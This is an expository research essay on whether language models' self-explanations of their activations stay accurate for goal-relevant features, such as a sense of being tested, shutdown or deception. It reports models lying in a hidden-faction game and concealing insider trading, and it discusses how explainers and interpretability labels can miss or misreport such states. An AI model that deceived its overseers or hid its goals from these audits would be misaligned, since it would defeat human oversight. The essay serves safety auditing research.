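# Does accuracy in explaining harmless features carry over to features tied to a model's goals?

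## What self-explanations are, and what one would like to infer from them

In research on the inner workings of language models, a self-explanation is a model's description in words of part of its own internal computation. Researchers copy a vector out of the model, feed it back in through a prompt, and ask the model what it stands for. Most of the explanations they have been able to check concern harmless matters, such as place names, points of grammar, or the topic of a passage. AI safety researchers would like to use the same technique to learn what goals a model is pursuing, whether it is concealing anything, and whether it represents its current situation as a test. Nobody can look up the right answers to those questions, so the technique's value for safety work depends on whether its accuracy on harmless matters carries over to them.

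### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the activation at any layer is a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes this sum as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

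The individual numbers in the vector are hard to interpret, because a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions work better. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for some property, and projecting an activation onto that direction gives a rough measure of how strongly the property is present. The working assumption is

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

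where h is the activation, each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept on the input at hand. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings, with known counterexamples.

Researchers mostly find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large stock of activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a kind of dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta whose activations have about 4,000 numbers, one public set of SAEs has about 131,000 entries per layer.

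The entries arrive without names. The usual remedy is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have another language model summarise what they have in common. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate this with a direction that is active on the tokens Tokyo, NYC and Paris, for which a suitable description would be "city names". Set beside it an imaginary second feature, active when the model takes the conversation it is in to be an evaluation and not real use. Its correct description would be "this is a test". The city feature is a benign feature: it stands for harmless content that no model has a reason to misreport. The test feature is a goal-relevant feature, meaning one that takes part in what the model pursues, protects or conceals, or in its belief that it is being tested. ("Belief" is shorthand here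 for an internal state that carries this information, whether or not the model ever puts it into words.)

### How a vector gets into a prompt

To insert an activation, researchers first run the target model, the one whose activations they want to understand, on some text and copy one activation. They then write a second prompt with a placeholder token followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". While the explainer (the model that will put the activation into words) processes this prompt, they replace its vector at the placeholder's position with the copied one. The explainer then generates text as usual, as if the placeholder were a word with whatever meaning the vector carries. For the city feature, they can skip the first run and insert the direction from the dictionary.

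Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, did this with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, using five copies of the placeholder and overwriting all of them at the third layer. They hypothesize that the layers share a single way of representing things because every layer adds to the same running sum, which would explain why an early layer can use a vector from a late one. The strength of the inserted vector matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they tried five strengths, from the original vector up to fifty times its size, and kept the best answer.

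In January 2024 Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, inserted activations into prompts with a pattern of repetition ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?"), so that the model would continue the pattern by naming what the activation represented. They used a related prompt to interpret a model's activations at the last token of "Alexander the Great", and got descriptions of Great Britain from the earliest layers, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander. SelfIE appeared two months afterwards. Both methods are convenient because they don't train the explainer, but a model that hasn't been trained to read activations in place of words may describe them wrongly. Later in 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The answers are known because the prompt that produced each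 activation states them, for instance by instructing the model to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. More trained explainers have appeared since 2025. Li and colleagues trained theirs on the labels of SAE features; Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wide mixture of questions; and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a reward for text from which a second model can reconstruct the activation.

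The model that gives a self-explanation may not be strictly the same as the model it explains. Li and colleagues fine-tune only the explainer and leave the target model unchanged, so even an explainer that starts as an exact copy of the target differs from it after training. Researchers usually accept a close copy as near enough.

### From features one can check to features one cannot

Researchers judge an explainer by its accuracy on features they can check by other means. People then apply it to features that researchers cannot check and believe the results, inferring that because it was right about the checkable features, it is right about the others.

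*SelfIE* contains an early example of this inference. Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a text adventure game, where the true state of every object is recorded. It recovered 60 to 80 percent of the information about those states, about as well as a linear probe (a simple classifier on activations) trained on a hundred examples. They then applied it to prompt injection, in which a user inserts text that gets a model to drop its safeguards. The explanations suggested that a string of exclamation marks had worked because it conveyed urgency, which may well be true. Editing the model to remove the harmful knowledge that SelfIE had surfaced also cut the success rate of such attacks by 84.66 percent, but that result doesn't test the explanation about urgency, which is supported only by the method's accuracy on the adventure game.

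Safety work probably can't avoid this step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training an explainer on questions and answers requires data where the true content of the activation is known, so the training stays narrow and the explainer has to generalise further.

There is a decent case for the inference. The city feature and the test feature are directions in one vector space, and the same network computes both. The explainer receives each as a vector of the same length in the same position. If fine-tuning teaches a general skill of turning vectors into words, that skill ought to apply to both features. Results from Li and colleagues fit this. After training on SAE features alone, their explainer could also describe whole activations and differences between activations, and it did better than a baseline that copies the label of the most similar training feature. It achieved most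 of its final performance with about a thousand training features per layer. Explainers that start as copies of the target also succeed, which Barez and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning draws out an ability the model largely has already.

Those tests varied the kind of vector, though, while the content stayed harmless. The whole activations came from ordinary web pages, and the differences came from factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France."

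There are also reasons unrelated to concealment to expect worse performance on the test feature. It is presumably rare. Cities often appear in news articles, but the text on which researchers train and test explainers seldom includes situations in which the model itself is being evaluated. Li and colleagues manually reviewed a hundred descriptions that had received the lowest possible score, and attributed 18 percent of them to features that are active less than 0.001 percent of the time, too seldom to characterise well. The test feature is also more abstract. A city feature can be tied to a word such as "Tokyo", but a suspicion of being tested may build up over a long exchange from an oddly tidy scenario and a few implausible details, rather than from any single word.

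In the same hundred cases, poor labels accounted for over 40 percent of the apparent errors, more than the explainer's own mistakes did. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as contrast and comparison, but the official label was technical language about computation. A human can catch that by looking at the passages. An automatic label for the test feature might easily be "exam instructions" or "formal questions", and an explainer trained on that label would learn the wrong name and score higher for repeating it.

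The lack of a known answer is the hardest of these difficulties to resolve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model's beliefs about being tested can't be observed. They can instead build inputs that look more or less like tests and see whether the explanations shift accordingly. This checks the trend over many inputs, but any single explanation could still be wrong.

All of this would also lower accuracy on a harmless feature that was equally rare and abstract. A gap in accuracy between city names and "this is a test" might therefore reflect only the difficulty of abstract concepts, and "the writer is being ironic" would be a fairer comparison. The transfer gap we want to measure is accuracy on harmless features minus accuracy on goal-relevant features that are otherwise comparable.

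### Three senses in which a feature is "about" shutdown

Suppose a researcher finds a dictionary feature labeled "shutdown". It might be a topic feature, which fires on text about shutdown, such as a news story about a power station closing, a manual for switching off a server, or a novel about a rebellious computer. It might be a situation feature, which represents that the model itself is about to be switched off and could be active even in a conversation where the word never occurs. Or it might be a driving feature, which pushes the model to resist shutdown, so that strengthening it makes the model argue or evade and removing it makes the model comply.

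A feature can have any combination of these properties. A model can represent its own imminent shutdown and do nothing about it. A direction that drives resistance might fire mostly on persuasive writing and carry a label like "objections and counterarguments", which no auditor would investigate further. Only situation and driving features are goal-relevant, and a topic feature is benign even if its label sounds alarming.

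The test feature divides in the same way. The topic version fires on school exams and unit tests. The situation version fires when the model represents its own conversation as an evaluation. If that activity also makes the model behave more carefully than it would with real users, it is also a driving feature.

The usual method of labelling is poorly suited to telling these apart. Li and colleagues train their explainer to identify which inputs activate a given direction. A correct answer identifies a topic, but it may misdescribe a situation feature, since some of the inputs that activate such a feature will look like the topic. It also leaves out the feature's effects on behaviour. Separating topic from situation requires contrasting inputs, such as a page of exam questions that has nothing to do with the model, and an evaluation of the model that never mentions tests.

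To show that a feature drives a model's behaviour, one has to intervene on the model. Barez and colleagues stress the difference between information that an activation contains and information that the model uses. A linear probe may detect a property with high accuracy even if no later layer uses it, because the information may be left over from earlier processing. One way to check is to subtract the activation's component along the feature's direction. If the model's behaviour changes, the information mattered, but if it does not, the test is inconclusive, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

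Whether a feature is goal-relevant depends on the kind of behaviour it influences, so causal influence alone is not enough either. Replacing the representation of Paris with that of Rome will change which country a model names, but nobody would call that a goal.

A good score on dictionary labels is therefore evidence only of skill at naming topics. Even if that skill transferred fully to a topic feature for shutdown, the features that safety researchers care about would remain untested.

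### Reading and reporting

A self-explanation takes two steps. First, the explainer has to read the vector, meaning that the information in it must reach the explainer's later computation in a usable form. Then the explainer has to report what it read in the text it generates. Either step can fail while the other works.

If an explainer is given an activation from a conversation in which the target model suspects a test, and it outputs "a polite question about chemistry", an auditor who sees only that text cannot tell why the suspicion is missing. The explainer may have failed to read it, because the insertion was too weak or because it never learned to pick up the relevant direction. Or it may have received the information and left it out. This could happen for mundane reasons, such as a prompt that asked for the topic or a training set in which no answer had the form "the model thinks that…".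 Barez and colleagues note that self-reports can change markedly when someone rephrases the question. They also list strategic misreporting among the possible failures, and a model with something to hide would give the same bland sentence.

Probes can help here. If a linear probe finds the suspicion in the target's activation, it is decodable there, and the explainer had something to read. A second probe, on the explainer's own activations after the insertion, can then show whether it got through. Where both probes succeed and the sentence still omits the test, the likely fault is in the reporting. (Likely only, because a probe can pick up information that the explainer had no means of using.)

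The text can also contain more than the explainer read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the insertion can add information that the vector never held. Chen and colleagues give the example of an explanation that reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction": the activation may have held all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from the model's habit of continuing a sentence. Their remedy is to score each word by how much the insertion raised its probability:

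relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, inserted vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

A city vector would presumably raise the probability of "Paris" a lot and that of "is a popular destination" hardly at all. Chen and colleagues apply the score to words that the explainer produced, but the formula doesn't require this. One could also measure whether the vector raised the probability of "test" in an explanation that never used the word. A rise would suggest that the explainer had extracted the information but left it out of the explanation.

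An explainer can give a correct explanation while doing very little of the kind of reading one wants. In text inversion, the explainer reconstructs the words near the activation and reasons from those, as a person with the transcript could. Barez and colleagues consider this problem severe and widespread in existing explainers, and they cite work in which models solved the standard benchmarks without access to the target's activations. Text inversion hardly matters for city names, since the city is in the text. If the conversation contains the words "you are being evaluated", inversion will correctly produce "this is a test". It will fail when the model suspects a test but nothing in the text reveals that suspicion, and those are the cases for which an auditor would want to look inside the model.

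When a self-explanation omits something, that is correspondingly weak evidence that the model lacks it. Barez and colleagues hold that self-reports alone cannot establish the absence of a hidden objective or of deceptive reasoning. If an explanation doesn't mention a test, the model may not suspect one, the explainer may have been unable to detect the suspicion, or the explainer may have detected it and written about something else, such as chemistry.

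## Descriptions of dictionary features, the usual test of accuracy

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of self-explanations on dictionary features, because each feature comes with a label that they can compare with the explainer's answer. Li and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and got an average score of 76.2 out of 100. How well that score predicts accuracy on features tied to a model's goals depends on where the labels come from and which features were averaged.

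### Making the labels and learning them

A label summarises the passages on which a feature v is most active. The feature's activity at token t of a text x is the inner product

a(x, t) = ⟨h(x, t), v⟩

where h(x, t) is the target model's activation at that token. To check a candidate description, Li and colleagues use a simulator, a second language model that receives only the description and a text and guesses how active the feature is at each token. Given "city names" and a sentence about visiting NYC, it should guess a low value at "visit" and a high one at "NYC". By this standard, the best description E of a feature is the one that maximises

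mean over texts x of corr( a(x, t), â(x, t, E) )

where â is the simulator's guess and the correlation runs over the tokens of each text. For the experiment itself they took ready-made labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, so a given label need not be the best one by this formula.

During training, the explainer receives v in place of a word in a prompt such as "What does v mean at layer 12?", and its weights change so as to reduce

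L = − mean over features of log p(label | v, layer)

This is the ordinary training loss of a language model, computed on the words of the label. It falls as the explainer gives those words a higher probability, and rises as the explainer shifts probability to a different description, even if that description is better than the label.

Li and colleagues held back 50 features from each of 31 layers for the test, 1,550 in total. The model has 32 layers, but Neuronpedia had no features for one of them.

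### What the scores measure

The 76.2 comes from a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which compares the explainer's description with the label and rates the match from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so 76.2 is the average degree of agreement in percent, not the percentage of descriptions that are right. Under the judge's instructions, "dogs and cats" scores 0.25 when the label is "farm animals", and "jazz musicians and concerts" scores 0.75 when the label is "music". If in doubt between 4 and 5, the judge should choose 5.

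To test the judge, one human annotator chose the better prediction in each of 100 pairs. The annotator and the judge agreed exactly in 64 cases and had opposite preferences in 3. With partial credit for near misses, agreement was 81.25 percent. That seems good enough for an average over 1,550 features, but less so for a judgment about any one of them.

A lookup table that copies the label of the most similar training feature scores 58.5, over three quarters of the explainer's score, and uses the vector only to find that feature. Training helps a lot, since untrained SelfIE scores 40.1 even with the best of five attempts. Scores also vary with the model. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, the base model explaining itself scored 43.5 and the instruction-tuned version 57.1, against about 33 for the lookup.

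The judge only compares one description with another, so Li and colleagues also report a simulator score, which is the correlation defined above, multiplied by 100, and uses the target model's real activations. The trained explainer scores 45.1 on the held-out features, and the official ("gold") labels score 43.3. The explainer's descriptions therefore predict when a feature will be active at least as well as the labels it learned from, which fits with the poor quality of many labels. But neither score is high, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. The judge can rate a description as correct even when it leaves most of the feature's behaviour unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the simulator.

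The explainer's simulator score is 49.7 on whole activations from web pages and 32.0 on differences between two activations. Untrained SelfIE scores 43.3 on whole activations (coincidentally the same as the gold labels on features), so training adds only about six points there.

Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels and web text, so it is not fully independent of the labels. Both scores also concern which inputs make a feature active.

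### How little sixteen features would move the average

Suppose that a fraction p of the test features are goal-relevant, and that the explainer scores S_b on the benign ones and S_g on the goal-relevant ones. The pooled score is then

S = (1 − p) · S_b + p · S_g = S_b − p · (S_b − S_g)

If the two groups are otherwise comparable, the last bracket is the transfer gap. The pooled score reflects it only after multiplication by p.

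If p is 1 percent, which is an assumption not based on any count, about 16 of the 1,550 features are goal-relevant. An explainer that did equally well on both groups would score 76.2 on each. If it scored 76.2 on the other features but got all 16 completely wrong, the average would fall to 0.99 × 76.2 ≈ 75.4. That drop of 0.8 points is smaller than the score's standard error of 0.9. The published 76.2 is also what we would see if the explainer had failed completely on all 16 and averaged 77.0 on the rest.

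Even if the explainer failed completely on goal-relevant features, about 37 of the features (2.4 percent) would have to be goal-relevant to lower the score by two standard errors. The number would probably be higher in practice, because the judge gives partial credit. If the label were "the model is being evaluated" and the explainer wrote "exam questions", the judge might well call that somewhat related and give it half marks. Sixteen such errors would lower the average by less than 0.3 points, although each confuses a topic with the model's representation of its own situation.

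The true share of goal-relevant features could easily be lower than 1 percent. Li and colleagues explained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. Such a model probably has few stable objectives to protect and no settled representation of whether it is being tested. If the share is near zero, the score doesn't mask failures on goal-relevant features, but it isn't evidence of success on them either.

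A breakdown of accuracy by kind of feature would help, and some partial ones exist. Li and colleagues give one average for all 1,550 features, and their review of the worst-scoring descriptions singles out rare features but doesn't sort by subject. They also found that the explainer hardly used the layer number in its prompt. When the number was missing or wrong, over 75 percent of the tokens in its descriptions stayed the same. The closest evidence on abstraction concerns a different method. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their explainer's claims about general themes were more often supported than its specific claims. That is mildly encouraging for an abstract feature such as "this is a test", but those claims were about the input text. None of these comparisons separates features a model might have reason to misreport from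 the rest.

### Adapters, and transfer between two kinds of harmless material

There is some evidence on how well accuracy carries over from one kind of harmless material to another. It comes from Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, who leave the language model entirely unchanged and train only a small adapter that adjusts the vector before insertion. The simplest version that works well is

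f(h) = α · h + b

where α is a single number that sets the strength and b is a vector that is the same for every input. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this comes to 4,097 trainable numbers. The training data are pairs of a vector and a label, and the loss is the same as before. Because the model that explains is exactly the model being explained, there is no worry that fine-tuning has pulled the two apart.

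Pepper and colleagues score descriptions of dictionary features by a test that doesn't refer to the official label. The model writes ten very short conversations that fit the description, and the hit rate is the percentage of them that make the feature active. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, descriptions from the best adapter had a hit rate of 69.7 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the labels it was trained on. In one example, which they admit they picked for effect, the official label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Fifty other features shared this label, which had a hit rate of 2 percent. The adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", had a hit rate of 100 percent. An explainer can evidently learn to write descriptions more accurate than its training labels, presumably because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over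 thousands of examples.

For the second kind of vector, Pepper and colleagues gave the model prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, took the activation at the end of each prompt, and subtracted the average over all topics. Here they count how often the adapter's description matches the right topic more closely than any other topic in the set. They then tested each adapter on both kinds of vector. The two feature columns below give hit rates for dictionaries from Llama Scope (the public set that Li and colleagues also used) and from the interpretability company Goodfire.

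| Training data | Llama Scope features (%) | Goodfire features (%) | Right topic ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope features | 46.1 | 52.1 | 8.7 |
| Goodfire features | 47.6 | 59.2 | 8.4 |
| Wikipedia topics | 39.3 | 47.0 | 79.4 |
| None (untrained SelfIE) | 30.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

All the trained adapters in the table have the simple form above. Those trained on one dictionary transferred well to the other but poorly to topics, where they scored under 9 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for an adapter trained on topics. The gap was wider for more flexible adapters. The one that did best on topics scored 93.7 percent on them but only 22.1 percent on Llama Scope features, which is worse than no training. A more flexible adapter trained on Llama Scope features named the right topic 0.8 percent of the time.

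Some of the gap arises because the test requires the right topic to rank first among nearly 50,000. The Llama Scope adapter got the right topic into the top hundred 44.6 percent of the time, so its descriptions often had roughly the right subject but were not specific enough to identify the topic. However, the Goodfire features and the topic vectors both come from layer 19 of the same model, and neither set contains anything we would expect a model to conceal. Changing the kind of vector and the style of the labels was enough to produce a gap of about 70 points. A similar gap on goal-relevant features would therefore be evidence of concealment only after ruling out an ordinary mismatch with the training data.

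Layers seem to matter much less. An adapter trained on all 32 layers had a hit rate of 65.7 percent on Llama Scope features, slightly better than the 64.7 percent for 32 adapters trained on one layer each. These figures come from a more lenient scoring method than the table's.

The constant vector b accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in the loss. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a default expectation about what an explanation looks like. Given a zero vector, which carries no information, the adapter still produces a generic description in the style of its training labels. So a large improvement in the loss can come from learning how labels tend to sound. This also suggests that if an explainer reads a feature only weakly, it will probably give a fluent description of something common in the training data, and an auditor would see nothing odd about it.

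The most encouraging result for safety is that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal content the model never states. Asked to complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues looked for the missing name in descriptions of the model's activations on 500 such questions. Descriptions from an adapter trained on topics included the name for 91.0 percent of the questions, compared with 56.4 percent for untrained SelfIE and 66.4 percent for an adapter trained on dictionary features. The adapter trained on dictionary features often just named the word at the current position, probably because many dictionary features stand for particular words.

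So an explainer can report an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the criterion was generous. A question counted as a success if the name appeared in any of its 6,400 descriptions, ten for every combination of layer and position. On the questions where both the trained and the untrained method succeeded, about 4 percent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. That is enough when one knows to search for "Plato", but someone looking for an unknown objective would have to notice it among thousands of descriptions, most of them about something else.

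Pepper and colleagues caution that checking labels against activation patterns may miss some safety-relevant features and may fail if a model learns to describe itself misleadingly.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show how a feature affects the model's outputs, which is where a goal would appear.

What activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output, even on harmless material. Munigety studied GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE yielded fifteen features that were strongly selective for particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7, compared with a usual margin of 3.7. With all fifteen removed,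 the model still got 98 percent of the sentences right. Among these features, selectivity and causal effect were inversely related (r = −0.56), so those with the cleanest descriptions tended to influence the answer less. This is one author's result on one task in a tiny model, and the exact correlation may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that one can't infer a feature's importance from how neatly its label fits.

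In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained explainers directly on the effects of changing a model's activations. They gave the target model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers, and replaced part of its activations with those from the same prompt about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted its own outcomes exactly right 64.0 percent of the time, up from 5.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, predicted Qwen's outcomes exactly right 54.1 percent of the time.

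This is closer to what an auditor needs, but most of the performance seems to come from the text. When Li and colleagues trained the explainer without giving it the inserted vector, it still reached 59.9 percent, apparently by using the prompt, the layers and the position of the replacement. Including the vector added about four points. The effects were also changes of a single word in a factual answer, which is very different from a disposition that influences behaviour over a whole conversation.

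### Features labelled "deception" during a lie

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test of the labels on goal-relevant behaviour. They adapted a party game in which each player secretly belongs to one of two factions. The model is the hidden leader of the minority faction and wins if the others elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players demand that it state its faction. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. One told the others it was a Liberal and shared their commitment to open governance.

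DeLeeuw and colleagues then checked whether the features that should be active during such a lie were active. They searched Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, for labels related to dishonesty. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. They were also inactive in selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a model acting as a stockbroker concealed insider trading from its managers. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active, and its activity may be due more to a prompt full of secret roles than to the lie.

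They also used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B to turn more than a hundred features up or down in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Many of the features had labels about deception, but the model usually kept claiming to be a snail. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie about being a snail but left the model barely coherent. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts that otherwise produced no lies, so at least one feature with a label about deception had some relevant effect.

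The labels may well have accurately described the kind of text each feature responds to. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal tracks a topic, and the sentence "I am a Liberal" isn't about betrayal, even when it is a lie. The researchers had hoped the labels would show which features take part in lying. The results don't rule out a feature that controls the lying, since the researchers searched by label and would have missed a relevant feature with an unrelated one.

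I would not put much weight on the details. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, they ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and their prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the model lies partly because it is following instructions. They also tested machine-made labels and never asked a model to explain its own features. But Li and colleagues use labels of this kind as the right answers, and their experiment on Gemma-2-9B also drew on Gemma Scope. An explainer that reproduced the label "deception and betrayal" word for word would get full marks from the judge, but someone who relied on that feature to catch lies in this game would have missed most of them.

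In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared its feature activity when it made the trade with its activity when it refused. Taken together, the activations separated trades from refusals fairly clearly. The features that differed most included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which few auditors would have picked out as signs of misconduct. But the prompts varied in wording, so these features may only have tracked which phrases a prompt contained. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no intervention on the features that would settle whether they influenced the decision.

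## Self-reports about injected concepts and about the model itself

An auditor would like to ask a model directly what is happening inside it, as well as give it single vectors to describe. Usually nobody can check the model's answer. But if researchers add a concept to the model's activations, they know what a correct report would mention.

### Adding a concept and asking whether the model notices

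Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called this concept injection and tried it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The results first appeared in October 2025, along with a shorter summary, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey made a vector v for each concept, such as bread, much as Pepper and colleagues made theirs for Wikipedia topics. Lindsey also subtracted the average over 100 other words.

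Lindsey then added this vector to the activations at one layer while the model read and answered a question, replacing h with h + α · v, where α sets the strength. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counts as a success only if the model answers yes when asked whether it detects an injected concept, names the concept, stays coherent, and reports the injection before writing the concept word. The order matters because a strong injection makes the model talk about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. Naming the concept is the easier half of the task and is close to SelfIE, in which a model describes a vector inserted at a placeholder. Detecting the injection is harder because the model has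 to register that its activations don't fit the conversation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain its successes. Most of the failures were denials, some of which were self-contradictory. With the vector for "ocean" added, one response denied any injected thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm.

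At these rates, a correct report is informative, but its absence is very weak evidence against an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, the absence of a correct report lowers the probability of one only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

### How much depends on the concept

Lindsey tested fifty vectors for each of five kinds of words: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", though it had some success with every kind. This seems encouraging for goal-relevant features, which tend to be abstract.

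The pattern doesn't hold for other models. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with 100 trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2 percent, but rates for single concepts ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well on vivid, concrete things like garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts it never detected included irony, karma and skepticism, but also pillows, silk and mirrors.

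That spread makes a transfer gap hard to measure with this method. About one in eight of the ordinary concepts injected into Gemma went undetected in all 100 trials, and nobody suspects the model of hiding those. The same result for "shutdown" would therefore not be enough to show concealment. A fair test would need many goal-relevant concepts, each matched with harmless ones that are about as easy to notice.

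Matching requires knowing what makes a concept easy to notice. Macar and colleagues computed the direction from the average unnoticed concept vector to the average noticed one. A vector's position along this direction predicts detection moderately well (a rank correlation of about 0.6). They then projected activations from ordinary prompts onto the same direction. Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fell on the noticed side, while prompts about abstract concepts and the model's own identity fell on the unnoticed side. These activations were not injected, so the result is only suggestive. But it gives a reason to expect Gemma to be worse at noticing content about itself than content about concrete objects such as garlic, even without any motive to hide.

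Models that notice an injection can also name the wrong concept. Gemma named the right one in 46.9 percent of detections for concepts it seldom noticed, and in 66.1 percent for concepts it noticed at least 90 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated Lindsey's test in large open models and concluded that they can often detect that something is off without identifying it. The models' wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things, typically "apple". Apples were also among the most common false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. An auditor should therefore expect a model that misidentifies a goal-relevant concept to name something harmless, even when nothing in the model favours concealment.

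There appears to be no published detection rate for concepts of shutdown, self-preservation or deception. Lindsey shows one successful report of an injected "shutdown" vector, made by contrasting two prompts, but describes the examples in that set as cherry-picked. Lindsey's word lists include "betrayal" and "secrecy" as ordinary vocabulary, without separate scores. A vector from the prompt "Tell me about secrecy" represents the topic of secrecy, and may not resemble whatever is active when a model is keeping a secret. Similarly, the dictionary features labelled "deception" were mostly inactive while models lied in the party game. Lindsey lists behavioural propensities and preferences among the things that future experiments might inject.

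### Where the denials come from

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma arrives at its answer. Using dictionaries similar to SAEs, they found some features, which they call gates, that are active by default and push the answer towards "No". An injected vector activates many weaker features in the layers just after it, and together these reduce the gates' activity. If that activity falls far enough, the model can answer "Yes".

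To confirm this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset up to 200 of the strongest gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they also wrote the start of the answer themselves ("Yes, I detect an injected thought…") and had the model complete it, the rate of correct names fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. So the model can still have usable information about the concept even when its own answer would be that there was none. In the terms used earlier, the model has largely succeeded at reading the concept but failed to report it.

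The gates develop in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Gemma's base version reports an injected thought about as often without an injection (42.3 percent) as with one. OLMo-3.1-32B, for which the developers have released checkpoints from every stage, learns to tell these cases apart when they train it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Earlier training on good responses alone doesn't produce this ability.

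Macar and colleagues suspected that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, which would hold back their reports of injected concepts. They computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between Gemma's activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and removed it from the activations at every layer. At a fairly low injection strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. The rate at which it both noticed and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. Four other open models also became better at telling injections from controls, though by varying amounts, and removing a random direction of the same size mostly didn't help.

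A second experiment tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning five models on about a thousand pairs of responses, in which the preferred response affirms some counterpart to inner states and the rejected one denies it. At low strength, this improved discrimination in all five models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Pairs that favoured an emotional tone also made the models report more injected thoughts, but many of these reports were false. Pairs that favoured cautious wording had no effect. The results depended on whether the model had learned to deny such states, which supports the idea that the denial is a habit that hides real information.

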